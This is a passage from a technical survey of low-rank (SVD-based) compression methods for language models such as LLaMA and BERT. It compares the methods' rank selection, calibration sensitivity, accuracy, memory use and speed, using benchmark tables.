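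If the sample contains no inputs along some direction, any weights for that direction fit the data equally well, and more precise arithmetic doesn't help. Parkina and Rakhuba add a regularisation term, which makes the answer unique, and prove bounds on the resulting error. A simple form of regularisation adds a small multiple of the identity matrix, λI, to XXᵀ. This is equivalent to adding λ‖W − W′‖² to the squared output error, which penalises distance from the original weights, the quantity that plain SVD minimises. Staying close to the original weights seems a sensible default for directions the sample doesn't cover.

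### Weighting by gradients

Inputs show how much a component changes a layer's output, but not whether the change matters for the model's predictions. Gradients carry that information. Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Compression with Weighted Low-Rank Factorization*, estimated the importance of each weight by its Fisher information, the square of the loss's gradient with respect to that weight, averaged over training data. If Iᵢⱼ is the importance of the weight Wᵢⱼ, the natural objective is to minimise

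Σ Iᵢⱼ (Wᵢⱼ − W′ᵢⱼ)²

over all matrices W′ of rank r. This has no closed-form solution in general. The trick of transforming W, truncating it and undoing the transformation works for S because multiplying by an invertible matrix preserves rank. Weighting each entry separately does not. A two-by-two matrix of ones has rank one, for example, but setting the weights of its two off-diagonal entries close to zero turns it into nearly the identity matrix, which has rank two. A low-rank approximation of the weighted matrix therefore need not become a low-rank matrix again when the weights are divided out.

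Hsu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every entry in a row the same importance, the sum of the row's Fisher information. This makes the weighting a multiplication by a diagonal matrix, so they can apply ordinary SVD to the weighted matrix and then undo the weighting. Their matrices have one row per input number, which corresponds to a column of W in the notation Wx. For a single token, the gradient of a weight is its input number times the gradient at its output, so a row's importance is the squared input times the squared length of the output gradient. The importance therefore reflects both the size of the inputs and the sensitivity of the loss.

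One experiment tested whether singular values measure importance, using a 12-layer BERT, an older encoder-only transformer, trained to rate the similarity of two sentences (the STS-B task). The experiment sorted each matrix's components by singular value into ten equal groups, removed one group at a time from every matrix in the transformer, and measured how far performance fell.

| Tenth removed | Average singular value, plain SVD | Performance lost, plain SVD | Performance lost, Fisher-weighted SVD |
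|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (largest) | 2.674 | 25.4% | 24.1% |
| 2 | 1.933 | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 1.622 | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 1.381 | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.176 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 0.994 | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 7 | 0.828 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 0.671 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 9 | 0.519 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10 (smallest) | 0.353 | 4.9% | 0.2% |

Under plain SVD, a component's size predicts its effect on performance well, except in the smallest tenth of components. Removing that tenth lowered performance by 4.9%, more than removing any other group except the two with the largest components, while removing the next-smallest tenth lowered it by only 0.1%. Since truncation starts with the smallest components, even a light cut does disproportionate damage. Fisher weighting reduced the drop from removing the smallest tenth to 0.2%. Plain SVD had a similar jump for the smallest group on most of the eight tasks tested, while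 Fisher weighting had none on any of them. Fisher weighting also gave a larger weight error for most of the groups that truncation removes first, so minimising weight error was clearly the wrong target.

Hua, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Numerical Optimizations for Weighted Low-rank Estimation on Language Model*, compared the row simplification with weighting each entry separately, using gradient descent to find the entry-weighted solution. They kept a third of the components, which shrank BERT from 109.5 to 66.5 million parameters. The intact model averaged 84.1 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Before fine-tuning, the compressed models averaged 42.9 with plain SVD, 59.4 with row weighting and 66.9 with entry weighting. Fine-tuning narrowed the gaps, raising the averages to 80.1, 82.2 and 83.1.

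Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits models trained for one task better than general-purpose ones, because it needs a specific training objective to compute gradients. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues used it to remove 20% of the parameters of LLaMA-7B, a larger general-purpose model, perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 5.68 to 1,727. That made the model useless, though plain SVD did much worse, with a perplexity of 20,061.

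### From ASVD to SVD-LLM

*ASVD* (Yuan, Shang and colleagues, 2023) uses the inputs much more simply and got far better results on LLaMA-7B. It uses a diagonal S that scales each input number by the square root of its average absolute size on calibration data, and it searches for a separate rank for each matrix. With 5% of the parameters removed, perplexity rose only from 5.68 to 5.78. Plain SVD with the same kind of rank search gave 136, so most of the improvement came from the scaling.

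A diagonal S ignores correlations between inputs. The earlier matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has components along (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the inputs have a standard deviation of 1 along (1, 1) and 10 along (1, −1), both input coordinates have the same typical size, so diagonal scaling doesn't change the ranking of the components. ASVD therefore keeps the (1, 1) component, as plain SVD would, with a mean squared error of (2 × 10)² = 400. With the full S, WS has singular values of 20 and 4, so truncation drops the (1, 1) component instead and the error is only 16.

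SVD-LLM's main change was to replace ASVD's diagonal matrix with the full S, a step called whitening because it makes the transformed inputs S⁻¹X uncorrelated and equal in size. A later version of the ASVD paper tests this replacement alone, keeping the rank search. On Llama 2 7B, the full S lowered perplexity from 8.91 to 6.86 with 20% of the parameters removed and from 159 to 10.6 with 30% removed, which shows that correlations between inputs matter a great deal when many parameters are removed.

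Whitening also made compression faster. Wang, Zheng and colleagues compressed LLaMA-7B in 15 minutes on one GPU, whereas ASVD took about 5.5 hours, nearly all of it spent searching for ranks. The follow-up paper, *SVD-LLM V2* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2025), sets a separate compression ratio for each matrix and changes the truncation step to make the error lower and more stable in practice.

### Dobi-SVD and Swift-SVD

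Whitening ranks the components within a matrix but doesn't settle how many to keep. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Dobi-SVD*, learn that number by gradient descent. While the model runs, they compute the SVD of each matrix's outputs and multiply the i-th singular value by

0.5 tanh(β(k − i)) + 0.5

This factor is close to one when i is well below k and close to zero when i is well above it, so it acts as a soft cut-off at position k. Because the cut-off is smooth, training can adjust k to lower the model's loss, with a penalty for missing the target size. LLaMA-7B has 224 of these positions, one per matrix, and training them took 8 GPU-hours. The main difficulty is that the gradient of an SVD has differences between squared singular values in its denominators, so it explodes when two singular values are nearly equal. The method replaces the unstable terms with approximations.

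Truncating the outputs directly does not save memory, because each batch of text has its own best output directions. Wang, Ke and colleagues therefore combine the directions from many batches into one set and project the weights onto it. On LLaMA-7B, truncating outputs directly gave perplexities of 6.36, 8.85 and 20.71 at the settings for removing 20%, 40% and 60% of the parameters. The corresponding compressed models, with fixed weights, reached 8.54, 13.54 and 46.18. Much of this gap probably comes from using a single ranking for all inputs.

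Dobi-SVD's headline result is a perplexity of 9.95 with 60% removed, but this depends on remapping, a technique that makes room for more components by storing part of the two thin matrices in 8 bits instead of 16. At a 60% saving, a 4,096 by 11,008 MLP matrix keeps 1,194 components without remapping and 1,638 with it. In a square attention matrix, remapping doubles the number of components. Without remapping, the perplexity is 46.18 in the paper's main comparison and 58.02 in another of its tables. The 9.95 is a real result for a given amount of memory, but it is weak evidence about the ranking because it comes from combining truncation with quantisation.

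*Swift-SVD* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computes the closed-form solution without S. As text passes through the model, the method multiplies each output vector of W by its own transpose and sums the results, which gives WXXᵀWᵀ. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the output directions in Uᵣ, and the eigenvalues are the squared singular values of WS. One eigendecomposition therefore gives the best truncation at every rank, along with its error. With 256 calibration samples, compressing a model to three different sizes took 753 seconds in total, compared with 2,213 for SVD-LLM and 31,703 for Dobi-SVD without its learned ranks.

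Avoiding the inverse also improves accuracy. On random 1,024 by 1,024 matrices in 32-bit arithmetic, Swift-SVD reached the theoretical minimum error, while SVD-LLM's error was 1.6% higher and Dobi-SVD's 4.0% higher. Swift-SVD also forms a matrix product that squares the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, but it never divides by the small singular values, so rounding errors in them have little effect on the result.

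| WikiText-2 perplexity, LLaMA-7B (intact: 5.68) | 20% removed | 40% removed | 60% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SVD | 20,061 | 52,489 | 105,474 |
| Fisher-weighted SVD | 1,727 | 18,156 | 32,194 |
| ASVD | 11.14 | 1,407 | 57,057 |
| SVD-LLM | 7.94 | 13.11 | 42.30 |
| Dobi-SVD, without remapping | 8.54 | 13.54 | 46.18 |
| Swift-SVD, uniform ranks | 7.91 | 13.42 | 64.16 |

Nearly all the improvement had come by 2024. Swift-SVD and SVD-LLM's whitening step minimise the same error, so they produce almost the same model. The whitening step alone gives perplexities of 7.94, 13.73 and 66.62, and SVD-LLM's lower perplexities at 40% and 60% come from an extra correction step. Swift-SVD's main advantages are speed and numerical stability.

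Qi and colleagues also report a large lead in benchmark accuracy, but their comparison with SVD-LLM is unreliable. With 60% of the model removed, they list SVD-LLM at 17% on WinoGrande, where guessing scores 50%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report 50% for the full SVD-LLM method. Its average over seven tests fell from 52% for the intact model to 44%, 37% and 31% with 20%, 40% and 60% removed, while plain SVD averaged 30% with 60% removed. SVD-LLM's perplexity of 42 was far better than plain SVD's 105,474, but both models scored close to guessing on these tests.

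### Dependence on the calibration text

All the activation-aware methods rank components by their effect on one sample of text, so the ranking can be wrong for other text. In the first example, W′ = diag(0, 1) is an excellent approximation when the second input has the larger standard deviation. On text where the two standard deviations were swapped, the same W′ would have a mean squared error of (3 × 10)² = 900, compared with 0.01 for plain SVD.

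Qi and colleagues measured how the choice of calibration text affects LLaMA-7B by calibrating either on the same type of text as the test or on C4. They tested on C4, WikiText-2 and Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers.

| Perplexity after Swift-SVD, LLaMA-7B | 20% removed | 40% removed | 60% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2, calibrated on WikiText-2 | 7.86 | 13.42 | 64.16 |
| WikiText-2, calibrated on C4 | 11.33 | 37.00 | 285.87 |
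| Alpaca, calibrated on Alpaca | 8.49 | 12.31 | 33.97 |
| Alpaca, calibrated on C4 | 10.51 | 16.40 | 78.27 |

The penalty for calibrating on a different kind of text from the test set grows as the cuts get deeper, and a larger calibration sample does not remove it. With 2,048 samples instead of 256, the C4-calibrated model still had a perplexity of 35.02 on WikiText-2 at 40% removal.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues had found a much smaller effect and concluded that SVD-LLM was not very sensitive to calibration data. With 20% of LLaMA-7B removed, calibrating on C4 instead of WikiText-2 raised perplexity on WikiText-2 by 9%, from 7.94 to 8.62. Qi and colleagues' figures show a 44% rise in the same setting. The difference is surprising because both methods minimise the same error, and it may come from how each group sampled C4. The smaller effect was also measured only at light compression, where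 mismatched calibration data does the least damage.

Differences in calibration data also distort comparisons between methods. Qi and colleagues list a C4 perplexity of 11.42 for Swift-SVD and 15.84 for SVD-LLM, both at 20% compression. The SVD-LLM model was calibrated on WikiText-2, whereas 11.42 matches the figure they give for Swift-SVD calibrated on C4. SVD-LLM scored 13.77 when calibrated on C4, which removes roughly half of Swift-SVD's apparent advantage.

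The individual components that matter also differ between texts. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) used gradients to measure the importance of each component in an untruncated LLaMA-7B. In the attention output matrix of layer 19, the components ranked differently on text from WikiText-2 than on mathematics questions from MathQA. The paper's method therefore chooses components separately for each prompt. This saves less memory than discarding components permanently, because those left out for one prompt have to remain available for the next.

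A broad calibration sample does not fully solve the problem, because the objective sums squared errors over tokens. A direction that matters only for rare inputs, such as those that require recalling an uncommon fact, will still rank low, so the method can discard it even when the sample includes those inputs.

### Optimising one matrix at a time

Even with perfect calibration data, the output error of a single matrix is only a proxy for how much truncation harms the model. In a gated MLP, for example, an error in an up-projection output has almost no effect when its gate is near zero, but it still counts in full towards the matrix's output error.

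Gradients can correct for this while keeping the closed form. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. To a first approximation, an output error e changes the loss by gᵀe, so errors along directions with large gradients matter most. Factor the average of ggᵀ as HHᵀ, just as S came from XXᵀ. If g and the inputs are roughly independent, the mean squared change in the loss is proportional to

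‖Hᵀ(W − W′)S‖²

The solution is to truncate the SVD of HᵀWS and then undo both H and S. Unlike the row weighting of Hsu and colleagues, this accounts for correlations on both sides of the matrix. *Complete-SVD* (2026) combines this kind of input and gradient information. On Llama 2 7B, using either one alone improved on plain SVD, and combining them gave the best results at every compression ratio. *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026) likewise reports lower perplexity than SVD-LLM's whitening when both use C4 for calibration.

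The other difficulty is that errors build up from block to block. *AA-SVD* (2026) criticises existing activation-aware methods because they often fit each matrix only to the original model's inputs. SVD-LLM's correction step partly addresses this by refitting one of each matrix's two thin factors, from the first layer to the last, to minimise ‖WX′ − W′X′‖, where X′ is the input produced by the already compressed layers.

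On LLaMA-7B, this correction lowered WikiText-2 perplexity from 66.62 to 42.30 with 60% of the parameters removed, but raised it from 7.94 to 8.25 with 20% removed. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore use it only for cuts of 40% or more. The correction's target is WX′, the output the original matrix would produce from the distorted inputs, so even a perfect fit would pass the existing distortion on to the next layer.

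Hu et al. (2026) designed *SAES-SVD* to target both the error within each layer and the error that accumulates across layers. At 20% compression on LLaMA-7B, they report an average accuracy loss of 2 percentage points, compared with more than 5 for earlier methods. This suggests that much of the damage from light compression comes from errors passed between layers, which a better ranking within each matrix cannot remove.

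## How far can MLP layers be compressed in practice?

A good ranking of the components within each matrix doesn't determine how many to keep. The simplest approach is a uniform budget, which removes the same share of parameters from every matrix. This wastes parameters because the model depends on some matrices far more than others.

A uniform cut also factors every matrix, and factoring saves memory only when the rank is below the matrix's break-even point. In Llama 2 7B, a uniform 10% cut therefore removes about a third of the components of every MLP matrix and 55% of those of every attention matrix. An uneven budget can leave the sensitive matrices dense and take the whole saving from the others. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues, 2026) compared uniform and uneven ranks when removing 10% of Llama 3 8B. Mean accuracy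 on six tests fell from 63.3% to 55.8% with uniform ranks, but only to 61.8% with the paper's uneven ranks.

### Dividing the budget by groups

SVD-LLM V2 (Wang et al.) groups the weight matrices by type, with all the query matrices in one group and all the up projections in another. Within each group, it calculates the output error that a uniform cut would cause in each matrix and lets matrices with larger errors keep more parameters. On its own, this allocation lowered LLaMA-7B's perplexity on WikiText-2 only from 7.94 to 7.91 with 20% of the parameters removed. Every group loses the same share of its parameters, so the method can shift parameters from an early up projection to a late one but not from attention to the MLPs.

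The full method, which also has a more stable truncation step, reached a perplexity of 7.12. That figure is hard to explain, because Swift-SVD attains the theoretical minimum of the same error but had a perplexity of 7.91. When Thoma and colleagues reimplemented SVD-LLM V2, its results were almost indistinguishable from SVD-LLM's at uniform ranks.

Ntovas, Doumanoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing What Matters*, group matrices by depth instead. Parameters can then move between attention and the MLP within a block, but every block loses about the same share. They also weight each output of a matrix by its importance to the loss, measured from the squared gradient at that output. With uniform ranks, this weighting gave the best BERT model in 35 of 40 combinations of task and compression ratio. With half the parameters removed, it beat the truncation of SVD-LLM V2 by 1.5 to 4.8 points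 on seven of the eight tasks. Weighting by the gradients of the weights, as Hsu and colleagues did, gave worse results than no importance weighting. Ntovas and colleagues tested only BERT and its smaller relatives, so it is unclear whether the results hold for large generative models.

### Zero Sum SVD and UniRank

Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Sum SVD*, drop the groups and compare individual components across the whole model. They start from the components of WS, the activation-weighted matrix that SVD-LLM truncates, and estimate how removing each one would change the loss:

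ΔLᵢ ≈ −σᵢ uᵢᵀ G (S⁻¹)ᵀ vᵢ

Here G is the gradient of the calibration loss with respect to W. Removing the component should raise the loss if ΔLᵢ is positive and lower it if ΔLᵢ is negative.

The algorithm removes components from each matrix in order of size, smallest first, so only the smallest remaining component in each matrix is a candidate for removal. It keeps a running total of the predicted changes in loss from the components removed so far. If the total is zero or below, it removes the candidate with the smallest predicted rise in loss; otherwise, it removes the one with the smallest predicted fall. For example, if the total is zero and three matrices have candidates with predicted changes of +0.01, +0.03 and −0.02, the algorithm removes the +0.01 component, which brings the total to 0.01, and then the −0.02 component, which brings it to −0.01. A removal counts towards the budget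 only once its matrix is below the break-even rank, and a matrix that finishes above that rank stays dense.

Abbasi and colleagues compared this rule with simpler ones on LLaMA-7B. All four rules in the table remove each matrix's components in order of size.

| Next component to remove | Perplexity, 40% removed | Perplexity, 60% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest singular value | 32,750 | 803,599 |
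| Largest predicted fall in loss | 369,350 | 182,452 |
| Smallest predicted change, either sign | 12.0 | 51.8 |
| Zero-sum rule | 11.4 | 45.2 |

Singular values from different matrices are evidently not on a common scale. Choosing which components to remove by predicted improvement also fails, probably because the estimate is only valid for small changes and many small predicted gains don't add up to a real one. The paper reports that the zero-sum rule beats the alternatives by a large margin, but most of the benefit comes from avoiding components with large predicted effects, and balancing the signs adds little.

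Han, Du and colleagues (2026), in *UniRank*, also sort every component in one pool, but without gradients. Their score for a component is

(1 − average cosine) × σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

UniRank scores components using the cosine between the residual stream before and after their layer, so components score low if their layer barely changes the stream's direction. On Llama-3.2-3B, this measure of a layer's importance correlated strongly (r = 0.88) with the damage from truncating that layer to 90% of its energy. UniRank keeps the highest-scoring components until the budget runs out.

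The score does not account for storage cost, so an MLP component in Llama 2 7B ranks equally with an attention component that has the same score, even though it takes nearly twice the memory. With 60% of Llama-3.2-3B removed, UniRank lowered perplexity by 41–62% compared with hand-set ranks, but the best perplexity was still 55.8, which is too high to be of much use in practice.

### The layer-wise error model and KFAC-SVD

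Thoma and colleagues predict the damage from every possible rank of every matrix, then search for the cheapest combination. Their method, Layer-wise Error Model Search (LEMS), gives a matrix that keeps a share c of its parameters the cost

S(c) × α × (1 + β)

S(c) is the share of the weighted matrix's squared norm that truncation discards. The factor α converts this share into damage to the model. The researchers find α by compressing one matrix at a time to 10% of its parameters and measuring how far the model's predictions move from the original's. The correction β is larger for earlier blocks because their errors pass through more of the network. The researchers fit it to each model using ten short trials. An integer linear program, a standard method for optimising discrete choices, then picks one rank per matrix to minimise the total estimated damage within the budget.

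| WikiText-2 perplexity, 40% removed | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform ranks | 33.97 | 18.00 |
| Search using S(c) alone | 65.70 | 32.57 |
| With α added | 27.56 | 15.58 |
| With α and β added | 16.08 | 15.07 |

Exactly optimising the wrong measure gave worse results than not searching. The depth correction made a large difference in Llama 3 8B and almost none in Qwen3-8B, so errors seem to build up quite differently in the two models.

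The components come from KFAC-SVD, which weights a matrix's inputs and outputs, using gradients for the outputs. GFWSVD, an earlier method of this kind, fits its weightings to the gradients of a few hundred whole sequences, too few to cover the thousands of directions in each matrix. KFAC-SVD averages over individual tokens, and 256 sequences contain about 524,000 of them. With 10% of Llama 3 8B removed at uniform ranks, the model's perplexity was 2,570 with GFWSVD, 10.14 with SVD-LLM and 8.49 with KFAC-SVD.

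Rank allocation mattered more than this refinement. Across Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, KFAC-SVD had about 26% lower perplexity than SVD-LLM at uniform ranks. When the ranks were set using LEMS, the two methods were nearly equal, and SVD-LLM was slightly more accurate.

With 20% of Llama 3.1 70B removed, LEMS averaged 66.6% accuracy and uniform allocation 62.6%, compared with 69.0% for the intact model. ASVD's search reached 64.1% but took 22.5 hours, compared with 6.6 for LEMS. The improvement in perplexity depends heavily on the text. LEMS lowered perplexity from 7.94 to 4.53 on WikiText-2, the source of the calibration data, but only from 21.42 to 18.50 on C4, where the intact model's was 7.65.

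Thoma and colleagues also applied the zero-sum rule to KFAC-SVD's components, without its optional gradient correction. With 20% removed, LEMS did better on all four models. With 40% removed, the zero-sum rule was less accurate than uniform ranks on LLaMA-7B (37.7% against 40.5%). But on Qwen3-8B it had the highest accuracy of any method (46.6%), despite worse perplexity than uniform ranks.

### Where quality breaks down

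The papers use different sets of tests, so their mean accuracies are not directly comparable. The last column of this table therefore gives the share of the uncompressed model's margin over random guessing that remains after compression.

| Method | Model | Removed | Perplexity | Mean accuracy | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEMS with KFAC-SVD | LLaMA-7B | 10% | 5.68 → 5.77 | 58.5% → 58.2% | 99% |
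| LEMS with KFAC-SVD | LLaMA-7B | 20% | 5.68 → 6.23 | 58.5% → 55.4% | 88% |
| LEMS with KFAC-SVD | LLaMA-7B | 30% | 5.68 → 7.39 | 58.5% → 49.9% | 66% |
| LEMS with KFAC-SVD | LLaMA-7B | 40% | 5.68 → 9.17 | 58.5% → 46.2% | 51% |
| Zero Sum SVD | LLaMA-7B | 20% | 5.68 → 6.74 | 55% → 50% | 79% |
| Zero Sum SVD | LLaMA-7B | 40% | 5.68 → 11.44 | 55% → 41% | 41% |
| Zero Sum SVD | LLaMA-7B | 60% | 5.68 → 45.17 | 55% → 32% | 2% |
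| LEMS with KFAC-SVD | Llama 3 8B | 20% | 6.14 → 8.04 | 63.3% → 56.8% | 78% |
| LEMS with KFAC-SVD | Llama 3 8B | 40% | 6.14 → 16.08 | 63.3% → 44.2% | 36% |
| UniRank, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 7.33 → 10.29 | 72.8% → 66.1% | 82% |
| LEMS | Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 2.81 → 4.53 | 69.0% → 66.6% | 93% |

A 10% cut barely affects LLaMA-7B's quality. Its quality deteriorates sharply between 20% and 40%, and at 60% its performance is close to chance. Llama 3 8B is more sensitive to compression, losing about a fifth of its margin over chance at 20%. The 70-billion-parameter model loses less at 20%, the only ratio at which Thoma and colleagues tested it.

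### Do MLP layers resist factoring more than attention?

MLP matrices are harder to compress than the query and key matrices. On LLaMA-7B, Zero Sum SVD kept more components than a uniform budget would in all three MLP projections and fewer in the queries and keys. Thoma and colleagues compressed one matrix at a time in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, and found the up and down projections much more important than the queries and keys. The evidence that MLP layers are harder to compress than attention as a whole is weaker, since the search by Chavan and colleagues often left attention's output matrix uncompressed.

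Size explains part of the difference, because the same percentage cut removes 2.7 times as many parameters from an MLP matrix of Llama 2 7B as from an attention matrix. Another plausible reason is that queries and keys affect the output only through the attention weights, whereas the MLP adds its errors directly to the residual stream.

Some methods treat MLP layers separately for this reason. SoLA, from 2025, keeps the weights of the most active hidden units dense and factors only the rest. FLAT-LLM, by Tian and colleagues, removes hidden units instead of factoring the MLP, and uses the Nyström approximation to adjust the down projection to compensate.

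Let h be the vector of hidden activations after the nonlinearity, and C the average of hhᵀ over the calibration data. Each hidden unit's score is its diagonal entry in C(C + I)⁻¹, which is high for units that are strongly active and hard to predict from the others. The method keeps the k units with the highest scores. If K is the set of kept units, the best linear estimate of all the activations from the kept ones is

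ĥ = C₍:,K₎ (C₍K,K₎)⁻¹ h₍K₎

where C₍:,K₎ holds the columns of C for the kept units and C₍K,K₎ the block for those units alone. Multiplying W_down by C₍:,K₎(C₍K,K₎)⁻¹ builds this estimate into a narrower down projection. Since there is no second thin matrix to store, there is no break-even point, and removing 20% of the hidden units saves 20% of the layer.

With 20% of its parameters removed, Llama 2 7B scored 39.7% on MMLU using FLAT-LLM and 29.3% using SVD-LLM, compared with 45.7% for the intact model. Llama 2 70B scored 67.4% with FLAT-LLM, 52.1% with SVD-LLM and 68.8% intact. These are whole-model results, and FLAT-LLM also treats attention differently, so they don't isolate the effect of the MLP method.

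Factoring with well-allocated ranks does at least as well as FLAT-LLM on perplexity. The same cut to Llama 2 7B raised WikiText-2 perplexity by 31% with FLAT-LLM (5.12 to 6.70) and by 11% with LEMS and KFAC-SVD (5.47 to 6.05), although the two papers' test settings differ. Thoma and colleagues did not test MMLU, where FLAT-LLM's advantage over SVD-LLM was largest.

### Repairing a truncated model

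Han and colleagues fine-tuned compressed models for 2,000 steps, which took about seven hours on one GPU. When plain SVD removed 40% of Llama 2 7B, uniform ranks gave a perplexity of 134.7 before fine-tuning and 28.6 after it. UniRank's ranks gave a much lower perplexity before fine-tuning, 86.2, but only a slightly lower one after it, 26.1. Mean accuracy after fine-tuning was 49.2% with uniform ranks and 49.5% with UniRank's, far below the intact model's 69.7%. The choice of factorisation mattered more than the choice of ranks. Dobi-SVD's components reached 61.1% with their own learned ranks and 63.1% with UniRank's, although Han and colleagues don't say whether these models used Dobi-SVD's 8-bit storage.

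Fine-tuning usually adds low-rank adapters, and merging them raises the rank of the matrix, so the matrix has to be truncated again. UniRank avoids this by training only the 8 to 16 lowest-scoring components that each matrix keeps. On Llama 3.1 8B with 25% removed, accuracy was 0.4 points higher than with standard adapters.

Abbasi and colleagues use a much shorter repair. If ΔW is what truncation removed and g is the gradient of the loss at the truncated matrix, they add the part of ΔW that lies along g,

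(⟨g, ΔW⟩ / ⟨g, g⟩) g

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and sums the results. They then truncate again. With 60% of LLaMA-7B removed, ten rounds lowered perplexity from 45.2 to 18.5 but raised mean accuracy only from 32% to 35%, on tests where guessing scores about 31%. The repair recovered fluency on Wikipedia-like text and very little else.

Local distillation falls between a single gradient step and training the whole model. Lillama trains each compressed layer to reproduce the original layer's activations, so gradients don't need to pass through the rest of the network.

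### Pruning and quantisation at equal memory

Comparisons between factoring and structured pruning, which deletes whole units or blocks, give conflicting results. Wang and colleagues report that SVD-LLM V2 beat three pruning methods on LLaMA-7B at every memory budget from 10 GB down to 7 GB. At 8 GB (a cut of roughly 40%), it averaged 42% accuracy and the best pruner 38%. Abbasi and colleagues found the reverse on Llama 2 7B with 40% removed, where Zero Sum SVD averaged 45% and four pruning methods 48–53%. LLM-Pruner, which was tested in both papers, kept about 10% of the model's margin over guessing in the first and 43% in the second. The pruners' settings may well differ between the papers, so neither ranking is secure. Factoring looks competitive when 20% is removed. At that level on LLaMA-13B, Zero Sum SVD averaged 68% and the best pruner 66%, compared with 70% for the intact model.

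Factoring clearly loses to quantisation when each works alone. Wang and colleagues compressed LLaMA-7B to 2.8 GB in three ways:

| LLaMA-7B in 2.8 GB | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|
| SVD-LLM V2 alone | 119 |
| GPTQ, 3 bits per weight | 16.28 |
| SVD-LLM V2 with 30% removed, then GPTQ at 4 bits | 9.97 |

The exact figure for SVD-LLM V2 is doubtful, because the same paper reports a lower perplexity, 99.6, for it at only 1.5 GB, and a model shouldn't get worse with more memory. GPTQ's lead is too large for this to change which method does better. GPTQ also dates from 2022, so a newer quantiser might widen the gap.

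In experiments by Abbasi and colleagues, moderate quantisation barely changed perplexity. They cut LLaMA-7B's memory by 60% by removing 20% of the parameters and storing the rest in 8 bits instead of 16. Perplexity was 6.73, compared with 6.74 for the 20% cut without quantisation and 45.17 when the whole 60% saving came from truncation. Quantising to 8 bits is therefore a better first step than factoring for halving a model's memory. Unlike Wang and colleagues, though, Abbasi and colleagues don't compare their combined method with quantisation alone at the same total size, which would be about 6 bits per weight for a 60% saving.

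Factoring also saves less memory once the weights are stored in few bits. Thoma and colleagues calculate that a square attention matrix takes 23.2% of its original memory when factoring removes 10% of its parameters and the rest are stored in 4 bits. Without factoring, 4-bit storage would take about 25.8%.

Low-rank structure can be more useful at very low precision. BitStack stores the sign of every weight in one bit and approximates the magnitudes at rank 16, then repeats the process on the remaining error. Llama 3 8B averaged 59.9% when BitStack compressed it to about 5.2 GB, while Thoma and colleagues got 60.8% in 5.1 GB by combining KFAC-SVD with 4-bit quantisation. BitStack must rebuild each full matrix before using it, so a model compressed to a quarter of its original size ran about 10% slower than the uncompressed model.

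LittleBit, another method from 2025, stores every entry of the two thin matrices as +1 or −1, with learned scales for the rows, the columns and each rank-one term. For an MLP matrix of Llama 2 7B, each term takes 15,104 bits plus its scales. Using 4,096 terms would take about 1.4 bits per original weight, and at 0.1 bits per weight, nearly 300 terms would fit. The terms are no longer singular components, so the Eckart–Young–Mirsky guarantee doesn't apply to them, and the method relies on further training to adjust the signs jointly.

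### Measured speed

Removing parameters speeds a model up much less than one would expect from the parameter count. The table gives tokens per second relative to the original model.

| | 20% removed | 40% removed | 60% removed | 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-LLM V2, LLaMA-7B, 4 sequences at once | 1.29 | 1.63 | 2.08 | 2.71 |
| LEMS, Qwen3-8B, 4 sequences at once | 1.14 | – | 1.61 | 2.01 |
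| FLAT-LLM, Llama 2 7B, 128 sequences at once | 1.10 | 1.17 | – | – |

The first two rows were both measured on Nvidia A100 GPUs with the same lengths of text. Removing 80% of the parameters gives speedups of 2.0 and 2.7 times, compared with five times if reading weights from memory took all the running time. A 20% cut, which models tolerate reasonably well, gives a speedup of between 10% and 29%.

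The speedup also depends on the workload. A GPU processing few sequences at once spends much of its time reading weights, so smaller matrices help directly. Arithmetic dominates when there are many sequences, and two thin multiplications can use the hardware less efficiently than one large one. Tian and colleagues measured up to 30% higher throughput for FLAT-LLM than for SVD-LLM. Since FLAT-LLM was never more than 1.23 times as fast as the intact model, SVD-LLM must have been slower than the intact model in at least one of those tests. Text length matters too. With half of Llama 2 7B removed, UniRank cut the time for a forward pass by 41% on 2,048 tokens but by only 21% on 64.

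Abbasi and colleagues report a far larger speed-up for Zero Sum SVD, 5.6 times on Llama 2 7B with 40% removed. However, they shortened the intact model's sequences to fit it on the GPU, and it used 1 GB of memory for activations while the compressed models used 8 GB. Much of the speed-up probably comes from the larger workload that the freed memory allowed. This is a real advantage on a small GPU, but it makes the result weak evidence of how fast the factored matrices themselves are.

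## Can a model be trained with low-rank MLP layers from the start?

When truncation ruins a model, the layers may need high rank, or ordinary training may have found a high-rank solution where a low-rank one would have worked as well. Training a model with factored layers from the start helps to separate these two explanations. If that model performs well, the trained layers don't need high rank, although high rank may still make the function easier to learn.

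### How a factored layer learns

In a factored layer, gradient descent updates the two thin matrices, A and B, separately. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product W = AB, and η the learning rate. One step of plain gradient descent changes a dense matrix by −ηG. In the factored layer the gradients are GBᵀ for A and AᵀG for B, so one step changes the product by

ΔW = −η(GBᵀB + AAᵀG) + η²GWᵀG

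The change in W now depends on the sizes of A and B as well as on G. For a single weight W = ab with a = b = 1, a small step changes W by about −2ηG. If a = 10 and b = 0.1, W is still 1, but the step changes it by about −100ηG.

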